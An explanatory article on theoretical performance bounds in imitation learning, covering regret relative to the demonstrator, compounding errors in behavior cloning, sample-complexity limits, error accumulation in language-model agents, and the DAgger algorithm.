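# Performance bounds relative to the demonstrator in imitation learning

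## What it means to bound an imitator by its demonstrator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying recorded examples from a demonstrator. For example, a computer records camera images and steering while a person drives a car, and a learning algorithm then fits a rule that turns images into steering. Nobody tells the program what good driving is. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program tries out actions and adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers tend to choose imitation when a task is easier to show than to score. Theorists study how much worse than the demonstrator an accurate copy can perform.

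Driving was one of the first tasks. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van along a 400-meter wooded path in 1988. That network had learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, with no human driver to copy. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau then trained it on a person's actual steering, which took about five minutes of driving. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never showed how to get back there. Pomerleau had to shift and rotate each image in software to simulate views from a car that had strayed. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) changed the aim to doing about as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without being told that standard. Proofs for plain copying followed in 2010 as "reductions",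 which convert the error rate of an ordinary classifier into a bound on lost performance. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived a bound on this loss that grows with the square of the number of steps. Syed and Schapire's concurrent paper, *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, also covered experts who act partly at random.

### States, policies and values

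Suppose an algorithm will copy a driver on one stretch of road, and the drive is divided into H steps, say 100. H is called the horizon. At each step the car is in some state, which includes its position, its speed, the surrounding traffic and anything else that affects what happens next. The driver chooses an action, such as a steering angle. The next state is partly random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This setup is called a Markov decision process, and one complete run of states and actions is called an episode.

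A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the theory, the human driver is also a policy, called the demonstrator, and the learned policy that copies it is the imitator. Most papers call the demonstrator the "expert", although the theorems don't require it to be good at the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their expert can be any policy, optimal or not.

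Every episode also has a total true reward, which measures how well it went by whatever standard matters and which the learner never sees. In the running example, each step in the lane has reward 1 and each step outside it has reward 0, so a drive's total reward is between 0 and 100. The value J of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode. The reward range R is the largest possible difference in total reward between two episodes, here 100. When each step's reward is between 0 and 1, R is at most H. R equals H in the example because one drive can get reward 1 at every step and another can get 0 at every step, but R can also be far smaller than H. If the only reward is 1 for arriving, R is 1 whether the trip takes 100 steps or 10,000. Foster and colleagues keep R and H separate so that a bound doesn't seem to worsen with the horizon merely because longer episodes have more reward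 to lose.

### The demonstrator's shortfall and the imitator's regret

Call the policy with the highest achievable value the ideal policy. Adding and subtracting the demonstrator's value gives an identity:

J(ideal) − J(imitator) = (J(ideal) − J(demonstrator)) + (J(demonstrator) − J(imitator))

The first bracket is the demonstrator's shortfall, and the second is the regret to the demonstrator. Suppose the ideal policy is worth 98 on this road (gusts of wind lower its value slightly), the demonstrator 90 and the imitator 84. The imitator is 14 below the ideal, of which 8 is the demonstrator's shortfall and 6 is regret.

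Imitation theorems bound only the regret, which is how far the copy falls short of the demonstrator. Better copying could remove that 6-point gap, but not the 8-point gap between the demonstrator and the ideal. If the demonstrator were a terrible driver worth 40, a perfect copy would have zero regret and satisfy every bound on regret, yet still be 58 below the ideal. Regret can also be negative, if the copy drives better than the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximize a reward, not that it succeeds. Syed and Schapire give the expert's shortfall its own symbol and remark that anyone whose expert is far from optimal should question the choice of expert. That is sensible advice, but the theorems don't cover that choice.

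The terminology in this literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the regret to the demonstrator the "imitation gap". *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the learner's "suboptimality", although it is measured against the demonstrator rather than an optimal policy. Syed and Schapire use "suboptimality" for the demonstrator's own shortfall. The symbol π⋆ means the optimal policy in their paper and the demonstrator in the work of Foster and colleagues.

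### A distance between whole episodes

We can bound the regret without knowing the reward by comparing what the two policies do. Let P(τ) be the probability of episode τ when the demonstrator drives, and Q(τ) its probability when the imitator drives. Each is the probability of the starting state multiplied, at every step, by the probability of the action taken and the probability of the state that followed. The road and traffic behave the same way for both drivers, so P and Q differ only in the action probabilities.

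An event is any set of episodes, such as all those in which the car hits something. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. Nobel (2023), in *Total Variation Distance and Kullback-Liebler Divergence*, identifies an event that attains this maximum, the set A of all episodes at least as likely under P as under Q. Adding any other episode to A would shrink the difference, and removing one would not increase it.

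The central inequality is that the regret to the demonstrator is at most R · TV(P, Q). The proof is short. Write r(τ) for the total reward of episode τ, and subtract the smallest possible total from all of them. Both values fall by the same amount, so the regret stays as it was, and every r(τ) now lies between 0 and R. The regret is the sum over all episodes of

(P(τ) − Q(τ)) · r(τ).

Outside A, the imitator's probability is at least as large as the demonstrator's, so those terms are zero or negative, and dropping them cannot lower the sum. Inside A, r(τ) is at most R, so replacing each r(τ) with R cannot lower the sum either. The sum is therefore at most R times the total of P(τ) − Q(τ) over A, which is R · (P(A) − Q(A)), or R · TV(P, Q).

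For events the matching statement comes straight from the definition. If the demonstrator brings about an event E with probability P(E), then

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV(P, Q).

The probability of any event E, however bad, is higher under the imitator than under the demonstrator by at most the distance. This follows from the reward inequality with R = 1, using a reward that is 1 when E does not happen and 0 when it does.

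Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that only three episodes are possible on the example road.

| Episode | Total reward | Probability under the demonstrator | Probability under the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the lane for all 100 steps | 100 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Leaves the lane halfway | 50 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Leaves the lane at once | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The values are again 90 and 84. The set A contains only the clean drive, so the distance is 0.85 − 0.78 = 0.07 and the regret can be at most 7. The actual regret is 6. The chance of leaving the lane at once can be at most 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12, and the actual chance is 0.10.

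Nobel also gives an equivalent interpretation of the distance. If the two drivers are paired, with their chance events linked so that their episodes match as often as possible, the episodes differ with probability TV(P, Q). In the example, an average of 93 of every 100 paired drives would match exactly. The regret can come only from the other seven, each of which can lose at most 100.

The inequality also limits how much better an imitator close to the demonstrator can be. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves it with an absolute value around the difference, so an imitator at distance 0.07 from a demonstrator worth 90 has a value between 83 and 97.

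### Why nobody has to write down the reward

The proof doesn't depend on the particular reward. P and Q depend only on the two policies and the road, so the same 0.07 applies to any reward with a range of 100. Suppose a passenger cares only that the car stays in its lane for the whole drive, and scores a drive 100 if it does and 0 otherwise. The demonstrator then averages 85 and the imitator 78, so the regret is exactly 7, the most the bound allows. Someone who wanted the car to leave the road immediately might give the demonstrator 5 and the imitator 10, and so prefer the imitator. The bound holds for both rewards, and for whatever mixture of comfort, speed and courtesy the actual driver had in mind.

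This matters because such standards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could specify a reward for driving well. A system that optimizes a written or learned reward depends on that reward being right in a way that a close copy of the demonstrator does not.

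The reward must be a function of the recorded states and actions, but it can be any such function, including one that depends on the whole episode. The bound also covers consequences that arrive after the last step, provided they depend on the driver only through the recorded episode. It does not cover anything the driver does that the record omits. For example, if the driver waves pedestrians across but the data contain only steering angles, the imitator can match every recorded action and never wave.

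To cover every reward at once, the imitator must match everything the demonstrator does, including habits that no one cares about. If two drivers always change lanes at slightly different points, the total variation distance between them is 1, even though the regret is 0 under a reward that ignores the difference. One of Nobel's examples shows how strict total variation distance is. It adds up n coin flips, each worth plus or minus one, and rescales the sum. As n grows, the distribution of the rescaled sum approaches the bell curve, and the largest gap between the two cumulative curves shrinks toward zero. Yet the total variation distance stays at 1 for every n, because the sum can take only finitely many values and the bell curve gives those values zero probability.

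Still, a guarantee that covers every reward cannot be smaller than R · TV(P, Q), because the passenger's reward above attains it. Much current theory replaces total variation with the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how distributions differ, which standard training methods control better. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates an analogous result for this distance, that for any pair of policies, some reward makes the regret as large as the bound, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, then, imitating well means learning the demonstrator's distribution over whole episodes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses distances of this kind, even though the method it studies infers a reward from the demonstrations.

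The alternative is to consider a narrower set of rewards, so that the imitator has to match less of the demonstrator's behavior. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided or which lane it is in, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals (they discount later steps, which changes little here). If the imitator's feature totals are within distance δ of the demonstrator's, the two values differ by at most δ, whatever the weights. The imitator may still differ from the demonstrator in ways the features don't capture. If the true reward also depends on something other than these features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omitted part.

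They tested this in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. After 30 iterations of the algorithm, they picked a policy for each style by inspection. On the collision feature, the nice demonstrator scored 0.0000 and the copy 0.0001, while the nasty demonstrator scored 0.117 and the copy 0.133. The experiment had no true reward, so only the features could be compared, but the comparison shows that the method reproduces bad driving as faithfully as good driving.

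### What the learner may do

The inequality applies to any imitator, however it was produced. How small the distance can get depends on what the learner is allowed to do during training, and the literature distinguishes three settings.

The most restrictive setting gives the learner only recordings. The usual method is behavior cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state. Its learning error ε is the average per-step probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured here on the states that the demonstrator visits. A small ε does not guarantee a small TV(P, Q), because one wrong action can take the car into states that no recording covers. In the worst case, the regret grows with the square of the horizon.

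In another setting, the learner can also act in the environment, still without any reward. It drives on a test track or in a simulator and sees where its own steering leads. It can then compare its episodes with the recorded ones and find, for instance, that it spends far more time near the edge of the road. Swamy and colleagues stress that such comparisons detect differences in the states the two policies reach, which comparing actions on recorded states would miss. Rajaraman and colleagues study a version in which the learner also knows the exact transition probabilities, so it can compute where any policy would lead without driving.

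The most demanding setting lets the learner question the demonstrator as well. In the form that Foster and colleagues use, the learner's current policy drives the car, and the demonstrator names the action they would have taken in every state it reaches. This lets the learner find out what to do after its own mistakes. But the demonstrator's time is expensive, and sometimes there is no one to ask, so learning from recordings remains the dominant practice.

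Many of the theorems also assume realizability, meaning that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. This assumption often fails for robots, which may lack a sensor that the human relied on or have an arm that cannot make the same movement. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that such a learner must make some mistakes, and argue that it therefore needs to interact with the environment. For example, recordings of a driver who never makes those mistakes don't show which of them would take the car off the road.

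## How copying errors compound in behavior cloning

Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes how behavior cloning fails in a racing video game. The learned rule predicts a person's steering about as well on new images from their laps as on the training images. Yet when the rule steers, the car fails three or four times per lap, and more recordings don't fix this. Each steering error makes the car's view less like those in the recordings, which makes the next error more likely.

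Ross and Bagnell bound how much reward a cloned policy can lose as its copying errors compound. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total reward over H steps is at most H²ε below the demonstrator's, where ε is the policy's average error rate in copying the demonstrator's actions on states the demonstrator visits.

### The proof

Assume for now that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state at a given step. Let ε₁ be the probability that the imitator would choose a different action from the demonstrator in a state the demonstrator reaches at step 1, and define ε₂ through ε_H the same way for the later steps. The learning error ε is the average of these H probabilities.

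Now picture two cars, one with each driver, that start in the same state and meet the same wind and traffic for as long as the drivers act alike. Up to the first disagreement both cars are in the same state, and it is a state that the demonstrator reached. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t. Adding up the steps gives

P(any disagreement) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_H = Hε.

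This step is called the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent, so the bound holds even if the imitator's errors cluster.

If the drivers never disagree, the two episodes are identical and earn the same reward. If they do disagree, the imitator's total can be lower by at most the reward range R. Hence

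J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ R · Hε.

With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, R is at most H, and the bound becomes H²ε. One factor of H is the number of steps where an error can occur, and the other is the most reward an error can lose. When the only reward is 1 for arriving, the bound is Hε. The total variation distance between the two drivers' episodes is also at most Hε, because the paired episodes differ with at most that probability.

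The proof assumes the imitator loses the full R once it first disagrees with the demonstrator, regardless of what it does afterward. No tighter bound is possible from ε alone, because ε measures disagreement only in states the demonstrator visits. Of two imitators with the same small ε, one could behave sensibly once off the road and the other absurdly. The bound becomes useless when Hε reaches 1, since no imitator can lose more than R. For the bound to be useful, ε must be below 1% for a 100-step drive and below 0.01% for a 10,000-step drive.

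### A road along a cliff

Suppose the road runs along a cliff and the demonstrator never goes over. At each step the imitator takes a wrong action with probability ε. Any wrong action sends the car over the edge, which costs 1 on that step and on every later one. The car gets through the first t steps safely with probability (1 − ε)^t, so the expected loss on step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Summed over the drive, the expected loss is

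H − (1 − ε) · (1 − (1 − ε)^H) / ε.

For H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected cost is about 4.9, against a bound of 10. The union bound accounts for little of the gap, since the car falls in 9.5% of drives and the proof uses 10%. The rest of the gap arises because falls are spread over the drive, so the average fall has a cost of about 51, while the proof uses 100 for every fall.

| Steps H | Chance of going over | Expected loss | Bound H²ε | Expected loss if the car recovered at once |
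|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | 1,000 | 1 |

The last column describes a forgiving road, where a wrong action adds 1 to the loss and the car is back in its lane by the next step. The imitator errs exactly as often there as on the cliff, but over 100 steps it loses about a fiftieth as much. Doubling the drive from 100 to 200 steps doubles the loss on the forgiving road and nearly quadruples it on the cliff. Most real tasks fall between the two. Bagnell recommends reading H as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can keep doing damage, rather than as the number of decisions.

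In the cliff example, at most one wrong action per drive matters. The loss grows with the square of H because the consequence of that action lasts for the rest of the drive, even though the imitator doesn't get worse at steering. In the racing game, the error rate also rises after a mistake. People call both effects compounding, and the bound covers both.

### What "tight" means

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call the bound tight. This means that no guarantee based only on H and ε can grow more slowly, because on some problems the loss is that large. The loss in the cliff example equals the bound if the imitator errs with probability 0.1 on the first step and never afterwards. Its average error over 100 steps is still 0.001, but each fall now loses the full 100, so the expected loss is 10. Ross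 and Bagnell's own example also reaches the bound. With its costs converted to rewards, the imitator's value is (1 − Hε) times the demonstrator's, so if the demonstrator earns the maximum H, the regret is exactly H²ε.

Quadratic growth doesn't require a cliff. Matti Kääriäinen had already found it in 2006 in sequence prediction, where a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct, and the program errs at a rate ε. In use, the program has to work from its own previous prediction. As Ross and colleagues report, the expected number of mistakes over T items is then

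T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

The formula fits a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. One slip puts the program out of phase, and every later prediction is wrong until a second slip puts it back in phase. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the program makes about 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it were given the correct previous item each time. A second slip has only probability ε at each step, so over a sequence of this length the program does almost as badly as if it could never recover. On very long sequences it is wrong about half the time.

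### Demonstrators who act at random

People don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and Syed and Schapire wanted a guarantee that allows for this. Their imitator is deterministic. At every step, on the demonstrator's states, its action differs from the one the demonstrator happens to take with probability at most ε. Write r for the highest possible reward on a single step, with 0 the lowest. They prove two theorems:

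- For any demonstrator, the regret is at most 2√ε · H² · r.
- The regret is also at most 4ε · H³ · r plus the demonstrator's own shortfall from the ideal policy.

If the demonstrator is close to optimal, the shortfall is close to zero and the second bound shrinks in proportion to ε. Halving the error rate then halves this bound, whereas halving the first bound requires reducing the error rate to a quarter of its value. Syed and Schapire concluded that good demonstrators are easier to imitate and can be copied from fewer demonstrations.

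A demonstrator might pick at random between two actions that are both optimal. A deterministic copy always picks the same one, so it disagrees with the demonstrator at least half the time, but it loses no reward because the actions are equally good. The theorems don't show this, because when ε is one half, both bounds exceed the total reward available. The bounds become informative only when ε is below 1/(4H²), which for a 100-step drive is one error in 40,000. If the error rate is a hundredth of that and r is 1, the first bound is 10 and the second is 1 plus the shortfall.

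The square root is an artifact of the proof. Syed and Schapire separate the states where the demonstrator nearly always agrees with the imitator from the rest, and the best threshold for this split gives √ε. A more direct argument applies the union bound to the demonstrator's drives. In at least a fraction 1 − Hε of them, the demonstrator takes the imitator's preferred action at every step. Each of those episodes is at least as likely when the imitator drives, because the imitator takes those actions with certainty. So the imitator can lose only the reward from the remaining episodes, which is at most Hε · H · r. This is the same as the classic bound, but it holds for a random demonstrator of any quality, and it is smaller than both bounds above.

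Rajaraman and colleagues prove a version that also allows the imitator to act at random. They define ε as the total variation distance between the demonstrator's and imitator's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's states. The regret is then at most H²ε or H, whichever is smaller. The contrast between √ε and ε is therefore no evidence that good demonstrators are easier to copy. The example of the two equally good actions still shows that an imitator can sometimes ignore a demonstrator's randomness without doing worse.

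### How many demonstrations it takes

All of these bounds take ε as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how small the regret can get when the learner has N recorded episodes. They studied tabular problems, which have a finite number of states, |S|, and in which nothing learned about one state carries over to another.

With a deterministic demonstrator, the imitator copies the recorded action wherever it has one, so it can make a mistake only in a state that no recording reached at that step. If the demonstrator reaches a state at step t with probability p, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the state adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This is small for very rare states and also for common ones, which the recordings almost certainly include. It peaks near p = 1/N and stays below 0.37/N. Summing over the states gives an expected ε of order |S|/N, and the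 classic bound then gives regret of order |S|H²/N. With the constant of 4/9 that Rajaraman and colleagues give for ε, a problem with 1,000 states and 100 steps needs nearly 900,000 demonstrations to bring the guaranteed regret down to 5.

Perhaps a cleverer algorithm could manage with far fewer. The example by Ross and Bagnell doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one particular imitator that happens to err at rate ε. Given a single recorded episode of that problem, ordinary behavior cloning has zero regret. Rajaraman and colleagues closed the question with a family of problems that defeats every algorithm:

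1. For each state and each step, chance picks the demonstrator's action in advance, so nothing about one action can be inferred from the others.
2. The demonstrator's action earns 1 and then draws the next state at random from the same distribution as the starting state.
3. Any other action leads to a "bad state" that earns nothing and has no way out.
4. One ordinary state is common, and each of the others comes up with probability 1/(N + 1), which is rare enough that N recordings often miss it.

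This is the same cliff problem as before, but the amount of data now determines the error rate. One example has 100 rare states, two possible actions, 100 steps and 999 demonstrations. At each step the imitator lands in a rare state 10% of the time, and about 37% of those states are missing from the demonstrations for that step. In a missing state it has to guess, and half its guesses are wrong. Its chance of falling is thus about 1.8% per step, and it loses about 55 of the demonstrator's 100 points. No algorithm can guess better. In general, for any algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which its expected regret is at least a constant times the smaller of |S|H²/N and H.

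Letting the learner run N episodes itself and ask the demonstrator what to do at each step doesn't help on worst-case problems. If the learner ever departs from the demonstrator's action, it falls into the bad state and learns nothing more in that episode. It learns the most by following the demonstrator's answer at every step, which only produces another demonstration. DAgger, the best-known method that asks such questions, therefore cannot beat behavior cloning on these problems. Its advantage depends on tasks where the learner can recover from a mistake.

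Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action does help. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this knowledge. It copies the demonstrator in the states that appear in one half of the recordings. In other states, it chooses actions so that it visits states as often as the demonstrator does in the other half. Its regret is of order |S|H^1.5/N, and they prove that no algorithm can achieve regret below order |S|H/N.

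When the demonstrator is stochastic, estimating the action probabilities in each state seems too slow, because even with one state, the total variation distance between the estimated and true probabilities shrinks only like 1/√N and grows with the number of actions. Rajaraman and colleagues instead pair whole episodes, and show that an imitator that plays each action as often as it appears in the demonstrations has regret of order |S|H² log(N)/N, regardless of the number of actions.

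One of the two factors of H in these results arises because the demonstrator may use a different rule at every step. The learner then can't use the demonstrator's action in a state at step 3 to predict its action in the same state at step 4. When the same rule applies at every step, training with log loss can make the dependence on H linear.

### Compounding in language models

A language model starts out as a behavior cloner. The people who wrote its training text are the demonstrators, the text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. During training, people wrote all of the text so far, but in use the model continues from its own output, like the program in Kääriäinen's example.

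The usual simple model assumes that each step succeeds independently with probability p and that no error is ever repaired, so a run of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula also gives reason for optimism. At 99% accuracy per step, half of all runs last at least about 69 steps, and at 99.9% half last at least about 693. An accuracy gain that is barely visible on a short test can therefore make the feasible task ten times longer.

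They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or recall from training. An addition counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This scoring separates new mistakes from the lasting effects of old ones.

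Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had made an error in more than half of their runs by turn 15. Accuracy on single additions also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the transcripts so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. It fell further as they put in more errors. Length barely reduced the accuracy of much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still did.

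Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from imitation itself, because a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue an error-filled transcript with more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue the text, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in their context. Deleting old turns helped the models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

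Unlike the learner in the theorem, the models in this experiment did not learn the task from a demonstrator's recordings, apart from a few examples in the prompt, and they were scored against the correct sum rather than a demonstrator's value. More importantly, the theorem fixes ε on the demonstrator's states and assumes the worst about everything after the first error, while Sinha and colleagues measured what happens after errors. Their measurements can't contradict the bound, but they help to locate a system between the case where it can recover from errors, and losses grow like Hε, and the case where it can't, and losses grow like H²ε. The running-total task is designed to be close to the second case, since one wrong addition makes every later total wrong unless another error happens to cancel it.

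A follow-up on the same Qwen3 models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), had them write down a counter and read it back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context hurt the counter's accuracy far more than it hurt the processing of individual items. The counter is the only information that carries over from step to step, so an error in it lasts longest.

Other studies look at agents, language models that carry out long tasks by calling software tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects evidence that errors make further errors more likely. In repeated runs of the Toolathlon benchmark, a tool call that strayed from the standard path was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would stray too, after controlling for the model and the task. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found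 that seeing a failed call and its error message made them more likely to write the same call again. In one set of tasks, they wrote the identical call 19% of the time after the failure, compared with 0% before it.

The harm an error does depends on whether the agent corrects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r and fails for good with probability b, so a fraction b/(b + r) of contaminations ends in failure. If the agent can't recover, as when it falls off a cliff, r is zero and every contamination ends in failure. If r is nine times b, one in ten does.

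Measured recovery rates are mixed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) classified the mistakes in failed software and computer-use runs. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its first mistake in only about one run in seven, although a sample of failures probably understates how often agents recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error. They did no better when they recovered from only some errors (18.0%) than when they recovered from none (20.6%). Hard tasks may both block recovery and cause failure, so these figures don't isolate the effect of recovery.

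A model that makes fewer errors isn't necessarily better at correcting them. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 was 66% accurate and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model was 94% accurate and corrected 16.7%. The strongest model's remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

Engineers can also reduce ε directly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that each agent handles one step at a time. At a constant error rate of one in a million per step, about 63% of million-step runs would contain at least one mistake, so reliably completing a run without errors requires an even lower rate or a way to catch errors before they spread. The method works only if the task can be split this way, which is easier for a fixed procedure than for driving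 a car.

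## Training on the imitator's own states: DAgger and its relatives

A driver who never leaves the lane can't record how to get back into it, so an imitator trained on those recordings has to guess after its first mistake. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples by letting the imitator drive. It can replace behavior cloning's bound of H²ε with μHε, where μ is the most that one wrong action can reduce value if the demonstrator takes over right afterward. The ε in the new bound is an error rate on the imitator's own states rather than the demonstrator's, so the two bounds are harder to compare than they look.

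### How DAgger works

On the example road, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The demonstrator drives a few episodes, and the learner trains a policy on the recordings, as in behavior cloning.
2. That policy drives. In every state it reaches, the demonstrator names the action they would have taken, but the car follows the policy.
3. The learner adds these states and answers to all the data it already has, and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
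4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, perhaps 20 times. The learner then keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

If the policy drifts toward the shoulder, DAgger adds views from the shoulder to the dataset, along with the steering that leads back to the lane. Pomerleau had to generate such views in software, whereas DAgger collects real ones that match the policy's own mistakes.

The demonstrator can also do some of the driving in step 2. At each time step of round i, the car follows the demonstrator with probability β_i and the policy otherwise. This helps in early rounds, when a bad policy spends much of its time in states a better one would never reach. The theory requires only that the average of β_i over all rounds shrink toward zero.

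Ross and Bagnell proposed two forerunners of DAgger in 2010. Both produce many policies, whereas DAgger returns one. Forward training learns a separate policy for each step of the drive. Each policy trains on the states that the earlier policies lead to, which are exactly the states it will meet. A 10,000-step drive would need 10,000 policies, trained in order, with no option to stop early. SMILe starts with the demonstrator in full control. Each round trains a new policy on the states visited by the current mixture of demonstrator and learned policies, then gives it a small share of the demonstrator's decisions. At every step, the finished imitator picks at random among all the learned policies, including the poor early ones.

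### One wrong action at a time

Suppose that a policy with a low error rate on its own states already exists. Let ε_t be the probability that it disagrees with the demonstrator at step t of its own drive, and let ε be the average over the H steps. Now imagine a relay in which the imitator drives the first t steps and the demonstrator drives the rest, and write J_t for its value. J_0 is the demonstrator's value and J_H is the imitator's. The values in between cancel in this sum:

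J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H).

Take the bracket J_{t−1} − J_t. In both relays the imitator drives until step t, so both reach step t in the same states with the same probabilities. In both, the demonstrator drives from step t + 1 onward. Only the action at step t can differ. It differs with probability ε_t, and the difference costs at most μ, so the bracket is at most με_t. Adding up the brackets gives

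J(demonstrator) − J(imitator) ≤ μHε.

The demonstrator can also drive first in the relay. The imitator then finishes the drive after its own mistake, which can add up to H to the total loss, and summing over the H steps gives behavior cloning's H²ε. The two results differ in who drives after the mistake and whose states are used to measure the error rate.

With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, the regret is at most 0.1, compared with 10 for behavior cloning. If a wrong action loses up to 5 before the demonstrator is back in the lane, then μ = 5 and the regret is at most 0.5. On the cliff road, μ is close to 100 because no driver can recover from a fall, so the bound is about 10, as it is for behavior cloning.

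*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) analyzes three small problems. In one, the demonstrator needs k steps to recover from a mistake, and DAgger's loss grows like kHε. In another, recovery is impossible, and every method can lose on the order of H²ε. In the third, one step is enough to recover, but behavior cloning can still lose H²ε because the cloned policy never learned that step. A small μ therefore helps only a learner that observes what the demonstrator does after a mistake. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) cites earlier work showing that when μ is much smaller than H, such a learner can need far less data than one limited to recorded demonstrations.

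Because μ depends on both the demonstrator and the road, a demonstrator who drives well in the lane but panics on gravel has a large μ. Ross and colleagues show that μ stays bounded as the drive gets longer if, within a few steps of any mistake, the demonstrator returns to roughly the states they would have visited without it.

### Finding such a policy

The proof assumed a policy that agrees with the demonstrator on the states the policy itself visits. Such a policy is awkward to train because each retraining changes the policy and hence the states it visits. Ross and colleagues got around this with online learning, a theory of repeated decisions. In each round, a learner commits to a policy and only then sees that round's loss function, which an adversary may have picked. No algorithm can guarantee a low loss in this setting, but some can guarantee an average loss close to that of the best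 single policy in hindsight. Researchers also call the difference between these two average losses "regret", but it is unrelated to regret to the demonstrator, so we call it the hindsight gap, written γ_N after N rounds. A no-regret algorithm is one whose hindsight gap shrinks to zero as N grows.

To apply this, let the loss function in round i be a policy's error rate on the states that policy i reaches when it drives. The loss that the learner actually incurs in round i is then policy i's error rate on its own states, which is what the μHε bound needs. Let ε_N be the error rate of the best single policy on all the states from all N rounds. The no-regret property gives

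average own-state error of the N policies ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

At least one of the N policies is no worse than the average, so its own-state error is at most ε_N + γ_N.

DAgger's retraining on all past data is an online algorithm called follow-the-leader. It has the no-regret property when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and γ_N then shrinks about as fast as 1/N. The number of errors isn't a convex loss, so in practice the learner minimizes a convex loss that is never smaller than the error rate. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so it doesn't meet the condition. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, note that no-regret algorithms may not exist for such policies. The theorem is still a good reason to try DAgger with a neural network, but it doesn't guarantee the result.

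If each round includes unlimited driving, about H rounds bring the own-state error within order 1/H of ε_N, and about μH rounds bring the regret within a constant of μHε_N, ignoring logarithms in both cases. With only a few episodes per round, chance has a larger effect, and the basic analysis requires on the order of H² rounds for the error and μ²H² for the regret. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would require only about H rounds for the error. For H = 100 and μ = 1, the orders H and H² are 100 and 10,000 rounds before constants, though 20 rounds were enough in their experiments.

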